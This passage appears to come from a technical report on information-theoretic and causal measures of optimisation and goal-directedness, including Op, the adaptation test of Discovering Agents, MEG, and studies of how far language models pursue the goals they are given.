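The agent with the four-position dial has 1 bit of mutual information with the dial but scores 1.5 bits on the entropy measure. It scores 1.5 bits because always pressing the same button, whichever one it is, leaves 1.5 bits of entropy, while the agent leaves none.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the baselines are different. The entropy measure compares the agent with the average result of its own actions when it takes them blindly from the actual starting distribution. The theorem uses the best result that any action could have from any starting distribution. Allowing for the difference gives a limit that always holds:

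score ≤ I(P;A) + best open-loop reduction − average open-loop reduction from the agent's own actions.

In an additive system, no fixed action changes the entropy, so the last two terms are both zero. For the dial they are 1 and 0.5, and the limit is 1.5 bits, which equals the agent's score.

This general limit is sometimes much too loose, as it is for the valve whose flow is the water pressure times the opening. Shutting the valve makes the flow certain to be zero, so the best open-loop reduction is infinite and the theorem sets no limit. The simple limit still holds for a regulator that never completely shuts the valve. The logarithm of the flow is the sum of the logarithms of the pressure and the opening, so the system is additive on a logarithmic scale, and the change of scale adds, on average, the same amount to the baseline's entropy as to the real entropy.

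### What one bit of observation can unlock

Wentworth conjectured that observing n bits allows an agent at most n additional bits of optimisation, and asked for a proof or a disproof. In his formal version, the agent receives a random goal and tries to bring it about, and the bits of optimisation are the information that the outcome carries about the goal. The light with the switch fits the conjecture. An agent who can't see the light can't influence whether it ends up on or off, but one who can see it can produce either, so 1 bit of observation adds 1 bit of optimisation.

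A password-protected device is a counterexample to the conjecture. It outputs any million-bit message the agent types in if the agent also types the correct 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs zero. An agent that doesn't know the password can transmit only about a billionth of a bit on average, but once it observes the password it can transmit a million bits. Observing 50 bits can therefore increase optimisation by far more than 50 bits.

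The password example doesn't contradict the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, because the theorem limits how predictable an agent can make an outcome, not how many different outcomes it can choose between. Without the password, the device is almost certain to output zero, so its output has little entropy for the agent to remove. Knowing the password doesn't make the output much more predictable, but it lets the agent choose the output.

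In a less extreme example from the same discussion, a device is equally likely to accept only even numbers or only odd ones, and it outputs zero if it gets the wrong kind. Knowing which kind it accepts roughly doubles the information an agent can send. This suggested that each bit of observation might at most double the bits of optimisation, but the light is a counterexample because it goes from zero bits to one.

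If optimisation is measured in Yudkowsky's rank-based bits and the default distribution is fixed, observing n bits can multiply an agent's best average score by at most 2ⁿ, a doubling per bit. The argument builds on a commenter's remark that an agent who can't make an observation can still guess it. If the observation has 2ⁿ possible values, a random guess is right with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the guesser then acts as an observer would. Rank-based scores are never negative, so wrong guesses can't reduce the total. The guesser's average is therefore at least 1/2ⁿ of the observer's.

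The light example reaches this limit. If off is better than on and the default is a random press, the blind agent scores 1 bit half the time, while the observer does so every time. An agent trying to produce one particular message from the locked device also reaches the limit, because knowing the password multiplies its chance of success, and hence its average score, by 2⁵⁰.

By the same argument, the original conjecture holds for a different quantity, the logarithm of the chance of success. Observing n bits can multiply the chance of success by at most 2ⁿ, which adds at most n bits to its logarithm. Observing the password raises the chance from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1, a gain of exactly 50 bits. So the answer to Wentworth's question depends on whether one takes the logarithm before or after averaging.

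Some readers felt that locks were a cheat. One argued that the world as a whole doesn't work like a lock, because if it did, we would have magic, and a small formula or gesture would produce massive results. Another replied that a few bits of knowledge often do have a large effect, such as knowing which catalyst to use to make fertiliser. The first reader then distinguished knowledge of the laws from knowledge of the current state. In a follow-up that models the world as a string of bits, they argued that an agent always has more bits of knowledge than of optimisation if its knowledge of the rules is counted uncompressed. They conceded that this probably isn't a firm theorem, because real knowledge can be compressed.

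Even where the Touchette–Lloyd theorem applies, one more bit of information can let an agent reduce the outcome's entropy by more than one bit. Harwood explains the theorem with a game in which a computer picks a random string of five bits and the player enters a five-bit string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. The table extends Harwood's figures to players who see three or four of the computer's bits before choosing.

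| Bits the player sees | Entropy of the output, in bits | Reduction from 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

Seeing the fifth bit lets the player remove another 2.83 bits of entropy, more than the first four bits together. The theorem allows this because it limits only the total reduction. The best open-loop reduction from any starting distribution is 1 bit, so the limit for a player who sees all five bits is 1 + 5 = 6 bits. Players who see fewer bits are far below their limits.

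### Inferring information from success

Harwood also infers from the theorem that an agent must have information about the initial state if it reduces entropy by more than any blind agent could. He suggests that such information is probably necessary for having a model of the world, though not sufficient. An agent may have a lot of information and waste it, like a player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each.

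This inference often can't be made, because the best blind agent may reduce entropy in a way that nobody wants. A member of Dovetail's 2026 research fellowship gives the example of an errand on a day with a 50% chance of rain. The errand succeeds if the agent goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one in dry weather. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.08 bits. But an agent that always stays at home removes the whole bit without looking outside, because it is certain to fail. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the successful agent looked outside.

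The fellow solved this by specifying a goal and using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the outcomes are from it. The baseline is the closest a blind agent could get to that goal from the actual starting distribution. An agent that gets closer than that must have mutual information with its surroundings, and the result gives a minimum amount that depends on how much closer it gets. The relation resembles the original theorem, except for a correction term that can't be removed entirely. By a standard calculation, the exact minimum for succeeding at the errand 99% of the time is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits of information about the weather.

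Replacing entropy with expected utility in the original theorem removes the information term, as another reader noticed. The theorem then shows only that an agent can't gain more utility than the best blind agent gains from the best starting distribution. This is true but nearly useless, since the starting state may be certain under that distribution, leaving nothing to observe. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg went beyond entropy in a different way, by extending Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to more general convex cost functions.

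### Agents that act repeatedly

When an agent acts more than once, its earlier actions affect the states it observes later. The mutual information between the full histories of states and actions therefore includes the agent's effect on the system as well as what it learned. For example, if the first action turns P into M = P + A₁, then P and M together determine A₁ exactly. For continuous quantities, this makes the mutual information infinite, even if the agent chose A₁ at random without observing P.

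Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey defined in 1990, counts only what flows from the states to the actions. For each action, it takes the mutual information between that action and the states up to that point, given all the earlier actions, and adds up the results. For two actions, this is

I(P;A₁) + I(P,M;A₂ given A₁).

The agent's information is zero if it acts at random without observing anything, and the measure doesn't count the same knowledge twice. Suppose the agent in the running example corrects P after one noisy reading, then reads the remaining deviation M and corrects again. The two readings have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 5. The first reading provides 0.81 nats and the second only 0.29, because the agent already knows P approximately. The total is 1.10 nats, or ln 3. With the best corrections, the standard deviation of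 F falls to 3.33, a third of its original value, so the agent's entropy score is also ln 3.

Touchette and Lloyd treated repeated action similarly, conditioning every term of their theorem on the agent's earlier actions. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports a comparable result for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback. It also describes an application in biology, where the number of signalling events limits how well a cell can control fluctuations in the numbers of its molecules.

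In a chaotic system, an agent needs new information at every step just to keep uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd tested this on the logistic map, a simple equation that repeatedly replaces a number x with rx(1 − x). With r at about 3.78, each step stretches small differences by a factor of 1.5 on average, which adds 0.41 nats of uncertainty. The controller could change r slightly, but every value it used also stretched differences, so uncertainty grew even under the best open-loop control, which doesn't measure x. To hold x steady near a target, the controller therefore needed at least 0.41 nats of new information per step. If its sensor could locate x only to within an interval of a given width, the controller couldn't keep x within an interval less than 1.5 times as wide.

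In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, a standard method for controlling chaos came close to this limit when the sensor rounded its readings to a grid. When the sensor had normally distributed errors instead, x varied clearly more than the limit required. The method responded in proportion to each reading and passed some of the sensor's errors on to the system, as did the controller that subtracted its whole reading.

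## Deciding which part is the agent and what it aims at

Every measure so far requires someone to choose which variables make up the agent. Op gives a score for any choice, even for a thermostat, where the right one seems obvious. The table, calculated for this report, applies Op to Bostock's thermostat without limits after 1,000 steps, with k = 0.01. P is the room's starting temperature and F is its final temperature.

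| Variables counted as the agent | Op in nats |
|---|---|
| The thermostat's state at every step | 10.14 |
| The thermostat's state during the first 500 steps | 5.07 |
| The room's temperature at every step in between | −∞ |
| Thermostat and room together | −∞ |

The last two scores are minus infinity no matter how well the thermostat works, because the starting temperature can affect the final temperature only through the temperatures in between.

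Dividing the thermostat into smaller parts doesn't change the score. Suppose it consists of a sensor, a wire and a furnace, each driven by the one before. Freezing any of them stops the furnace from responding, so each part scores 10.14, as does any combination of parts. *The ground of optimization* avoids the problem by treating the thing that steers and the thing it steers as a single system, but then there is no way to tell which part has the goal.

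### Suppressed and amplified causes

In his December 2023 post *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization*, Bostock suggested using Op to find the agent. He takes a provisional agent A and a later variable F, and sorts past variables by their scores. The exact thresholds are reconstructed from the post's wording.

- A past variable is suppressed if A's response removes its local influence on F, so that Op is infinite. Bostock calls these variables A's "victims".
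- A past variable is amplified if freezing A greatly reduces its influence on F, so that Op is strongly negative. Bostock calls these "utility-function-like", because their influence flows through A.
- The rest are neither.

The same thermostat provides examples of all three. The figures, calculated for this report, show how much the final room temperature changes when each past variable changes by one degree.

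| Past variable | Effect with the thermostat frozen | Effect with the response | Op |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting temperature | 1 | 0.00004 | 10.14 |
| Setting of the dial | 0 | 1.00 | −∞ |
| Sensor error at step 990 | 0 | −0.009 | −∞ |
| Draught at the last step | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The starting temperature's score of 10.14 is large but not infinite, so it counts as suppressed only if we relax the definition a little. The dial is amplified, which fits the idea that it sets the thermostat's target. But the sensor error gets the same score as the dial, even though it changes the room's temperature by less than a hundredth of a degree and nobody would call it part of the thermostat's goal.

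Bostock conjectured that a powerful optimiser should suppress past influences on a large part of the future, which he calls its domain, and have large Op values there. He also conjectured that suppressed variables "get a pretty rough deal", so it would be bad to be a person among them. Only amplified variables would get a good deal, so an AI would be aligned only if its amplified set contained its creators.

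The conjectures about people confuse influence with welfare. A car that corrects its driver's small steering errors suppresses them, and the driver is better off. Conversely, suppose a burglar watches a house and breaks in when the owners leave. Their departure affects what happens to their jewellery only through the burglar, so the burglar amplifies it, and the owners are much worse off. The worry is still partly justified, because if an AI cancelled out people's every choice, they would lose control of their future even if they liked the result.

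### Choosing the agent so that the sorting is clean

A past variable can be suppressed for one later variable and amplified for another. Bostock suggested that a sensible choice of A would minimise this, so that past variables divide cleanly into a suppressed set and an amplified set.

An ordinary thermostat fails this test once the model includes a gas bill. A cold morning has little effect on the evening's room temperature, because the furnace runs for longer. The bill rises for the same reason, and it wouldn't have risen if the furnace's running time had been held fixed. The furnace's response therefore suppresses the cold morning's effect on the temperature but amplifies its effect on the bill. The same will happen with any agent that resists a disturbance by responding to it, if its actions leave some trace of their own. The sorting can be clean only if the modeller leaves such traces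 out of the future variables, which requires knowing which actions belong to the agent.

Bostock also suggested starting with a very large A and moving variables out of it one at a time, though he said this might not always work. If moving a variable out makes A's domain much smaller, that variable is probably important to the agent. In the table above, this method does exclude the room, because A suppresses nothing until the room is outside it. But it can't settle on a boundary inside the thermostat. Taking out the sensor changes nothing while the wire and furnace remain, and taking out the wire changes nothing while the furnace remains. The last part left looks like the whole agent, and which part that is depends on the order of removal.

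### The football exchange

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, asked why anyone should call the amplified set "utility". A list of the things an agent responds to reveals a lot about the agent, but not what it does with them. Both teams in a football match respond to the position of the ball, but want it to go in opposite directions.

Bostock replied that the ball is suppressed, because the players keep forcing it towards a goal and its present position gives little information about where it will be much later. He thought the position of the opponent's goal would be a better example of an amplified variable, and that each team's utility function contains a robust pointer to that position.

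The point about the ball is doubtful. A variable can be a poor predictor because its influence dies out, or because its influence grows until its effects can't be predicted, as in the Lorenz system. Moving the ball a few centimetres may turn a pass into an interception and change the rest of the match. The sign of Op depends on how that effect compares with the effect when the players repeat their original movements regardless of the ball, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

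The example of the goal is better, because moving a goal changes the ball's path mainly by changing what the players do. It doesn't answer Steiner, though. If one agent moves F to the position of a marker G and another moves F to −G, Op is minus infinity for both, because it doesn't depend on the direction of the response. The amplified set may identify what an agent's goal refers to, but not whether the agent is seeking or avoiding it.

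### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions affected the world differently. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability p and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q and otherwise on the left. The experimenter changes p and q and gives the mouse time to learn about each change.

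| Change | p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Chance of cheese if it goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| Ice usually reverses the move | 0.25 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| Ice slightly more slippery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 42% | 58% |

A mouse that wants cheese goes right at first and switches to left in the second and third rows. In the last row it has no reason to switch, so an experimenter who tried only that change would learn nothing.

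So far the mouse might want either the cheese or just to be on a particular square. To find out which, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that cares only about cheese then stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. The general procedure cuts each variable off from everything it affects and checks whether the agent still adapts to changes in how that variable comes about. If it does, the agent values that variable for its own sake. The procedure also cuts off the effects of the agent's own action, because a real decision should stop adapting once it no longer affects anything.

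A version of this experiment happens in football at half-time, when the teams change ends. This reverses how the ball's position affects the score, and each team starts attacking the other way. Their reaction provides the information about direction that is missing from Op.

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the machine on in a cold room even if someone swapped its heater for a cooler. In the running example, the equivalent swap changes F = P + A to F = P − A. An agent that keeps the rule A = −0.8P produces F = 1.8P, and its Op falls from 1.61 to −0.59. An agent that adapted would change its rule to A = 0.8P and keep its Op at 1.61.

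Kenton and colleagues point out that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. So the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, though the thermostat alone isn't. Similarly, they count the process of training a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer learns.

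The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward they will bring. The actor adapts to the critic's predictions, and the critic adapts to the rewards, so a detailed model contains two agents with different goals. A coarser model of the same system is also accurate, but contains one agent that seeks reward. A third model, in which only the critic is an agent, looks reasonable but wrongly suggests that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

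### What the adaptation test requires

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, and groups them into agents, if several assumptions hold. The experimenter must be able to change how every variable depends on its causes, in any way, and the agents must know about each change. The agents must also always respond optimally and break ties in a consistent order, so that they never switch without a reason. An experimenter could do much of this in a small simulation, but could hardly do it with a person or a company.

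The procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer, because it draws an arrow whenever a change in the world makes any difference to the policy. It draws the same arrow for a mouse that reliably switches sides and for one whose choices shift by 1%. MacDermott and colleagues consider this too coarse, since agency seems to come in degrees.

They also object that the test depends on how someone writes down the model. Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables from "mechanism" variables, such as p and q, which set how the ordinary ones depend on each other. In one model, the location of the cheese is a mechanism variable that the experimenter varies between trials. In another, it is an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. The causal structure is the same in both, but the procedure finds an agent only in the first.

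### How well a goal predicts decisions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how goal-directed a system is and doesn't need mechanism variables. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. MEG measures how much attributing goals helps with that prediction.

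The modeller chooses which variables to treat as decisions and proposes a utility function U. A prediction from U alone shouldn't assume that the agent is perfect, so for each level of expected utility the agent could achieve, we take the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. For a single decision d after an observation s, these policies have the form

π(d given s) = exp(β × EU(d, s)) ÷ Σ exp(β × EU(d′, s)),

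where EU(d, s) is the expected utility of d in situation s and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses better options. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the policy approaches the best one. When β is negative, the policy prefers worse options.

MEG then finds the β that best predicts what the agent actually does, and compares the prediction with random guessing among the n options:

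MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π(D given S) − ln(1/n)].

The average is over the agent's actual behaviour. If the agent makes several decisions, their terms add up. If it makes them in sequence, the expected utility also has to account for its later choices.

A mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Utility is +1 with cheese and −1 without. The predicted chance of going towards the cheese is 1/(1 + e^(−2β)), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

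A score of 0.19 can be read as the average evidence per choice. After ten choices, the cheese-seeking model typically gives the mouse's behaviour about seven times the probability that the random model gives it.

MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties:

- Adding a constant to U, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves MEG the same.
- MEG is never negative. It is zero for random choices, and reaches its maximum, the sum of ln n over all decisions, if the policy is the only optimal one.
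- MEG is zero if the decisions can't affect the utility.
- If decisions affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, MEG is at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the distant outcome. An agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because the multiplier can be negative. This makes sense if MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. A footnote suggests making the score negative when the agent does worse than random, which would also distinguish the two football teams.

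If the goal is unknown, MEG can be defined as the highest score that any utility function in some class gets, for example the class of all functions of chosen target variables. The choice of targets matters a great deal. If the target is the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always find a utility function that rewards exactly what the agent did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative.

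### The cliff experiments

They tested MEG in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts at the top left and must reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. 30% of the time, wind blows it one square further up than it intended. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and any other square −1. The table gives MEG for this known utility function and for the best one a small neural network could find.

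| Policy | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random move 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random move 30% of the time | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random move 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random move 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |

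A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. MacDermott and colleagues report that MEG for the known utility falls as the goal grows, except for a rise between three and four squares, which they don't explain. For an unknown utility the score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its moves better. In the first row the unknown utility scores lower than the known one, possibly because the search, which gives only a lower bound, missed the best utility function.

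The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprising for a policy that is still optimal nine times out of ten. A likely reason is that the model in MEG gives serious mistakes a much lower probability than minor ones, while this agent steps off the cliff as often as it takes a harmless detour. In a small example calculated for this report, an agent makes two choices between two options and gets each wrong 5% of the time. MEG is 0.99 nats if both mistakes are equally bad, but 0.56 nats if one is twenty times as bad as the other. A low score for a known goal can therefore mean that the agent doesn't avoid serious mistakes more than minor ones, rather than that it has no goal.

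### Where MEG and Op disagree

MEG measures how well a goal predicts an agent's decisions, while Op measures how the agent's response affects the outcome. To compare them, let P in the running example be 10 or −10 with equal probability, and let the agent choose A from the eleven even numbers from −10 to 10. The figures are this report's own calculations, in nats, and Op is calculated from the difference in F between the two values of P.

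| Agent's rule | Op | MEG, F close to 0 | MEG, F as low as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = −0.8P | 1.61 | 1.01 | 0 |
| A = −P | infinite | 2.40 | 0 |
| A = −10, always | 0 | 0 | 2.40 |

The last agent ignores P, so its Op is zero, but the goal of minimising F predicts its choices perfectly. The agent that goes 80% of the way gets less than half the maximum MEG for the goal of making F zero, because it always takes the second-best option. A goal of keeping F exactly 2 away from zero would predict its choices perfectly.

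MEG also doesn't measure how much the decisions matter. If the cheese-seeking mouse were on ice so slippery that it ended up where it intended only 51% of the time, its MEG would still be 0.69, because it would still always choose the right direction. But it would get the cheese 51% of the time instead of the 50% it would get at random, making the outcome less than a thousandth of a bit more predictable. If 51% became exactly 50%, the decisions would make no difference and MEG would jump to zero.

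### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good, so MEG is zero whatever the mouse does. They point out that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so every behaviour, even wandering at random, is equally goal-directed.

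This is a fair objection to reading a MEG of zero as "no goal". It has less force against MacDermott and colleagues, who describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A mouse in an empty maze provides no such evidence, but moving it to a maze with cheese would.

Their point about granularity is harder to answer. Someone who wants to win a tennis match and someone who wants to win it by a certain margin may play identically, and any goal can be divided further in this way. MEG gives both goals the same score if they predict the same decisions, and a finer list of outcomes may change the score. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that watch each other. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, and models that allow for this quickly become too large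 to solve.

They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since their measure, MEG, is explicitly about how useful a model is for prediction. But once people have agreed on the variables and the range of situations, the fit is a matter of fact. The range matters because, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different opening move takes them to different parts of the environment. They suggest combining MEG with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, to see whether a goal still predicts behaviour when circumstances change.

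### Tests on language models

Two studies have measured the goal-directedness of language models by other methods. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how much of its ability a model uses when given a task. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

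In an invented example, random choices give a tower 15 cm high, a model builds one of 15.9 cm, and its skill at measuring blocks would have allowed 16.2 cm. Its score is the height it gained over random choices divided by the gain its skill allowed, which is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. A model with little skill can still score 1 if it does its best, whereas MEG can't distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of effort.

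To estimate each model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested it separately on parts of the task, such as finding the height of a block from noisy measurements. All eight models, which dated from spring 2025 or earlier, took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and remarked that it should probably measure more, but did not. Most models did not fully use their abilities, and telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models themselves. But the score measures only how fully a model uses its abilities towards the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal instead.

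Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared GPT-OSS-20B's moves with the best possible moves in fully visible mazes. The model's accuracy fell as the mazes became larger and had more walls, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. The researchers also decoded a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activations, and found its moves broadly consistent with that map. A purely behavioural score would count a move based on a wrong map as a failure to pursue the goal.

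One experiment by Arghal and colleagues comes close to the adaptation test. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The model clearly adapted, so the key had mostly been a means of reaching the goal. A yes-or-no test would show only that the model adapted. It could have collected the useless key because of a weak preference for keys, a habit from training or confusion, and they would need further interventions to tell which.
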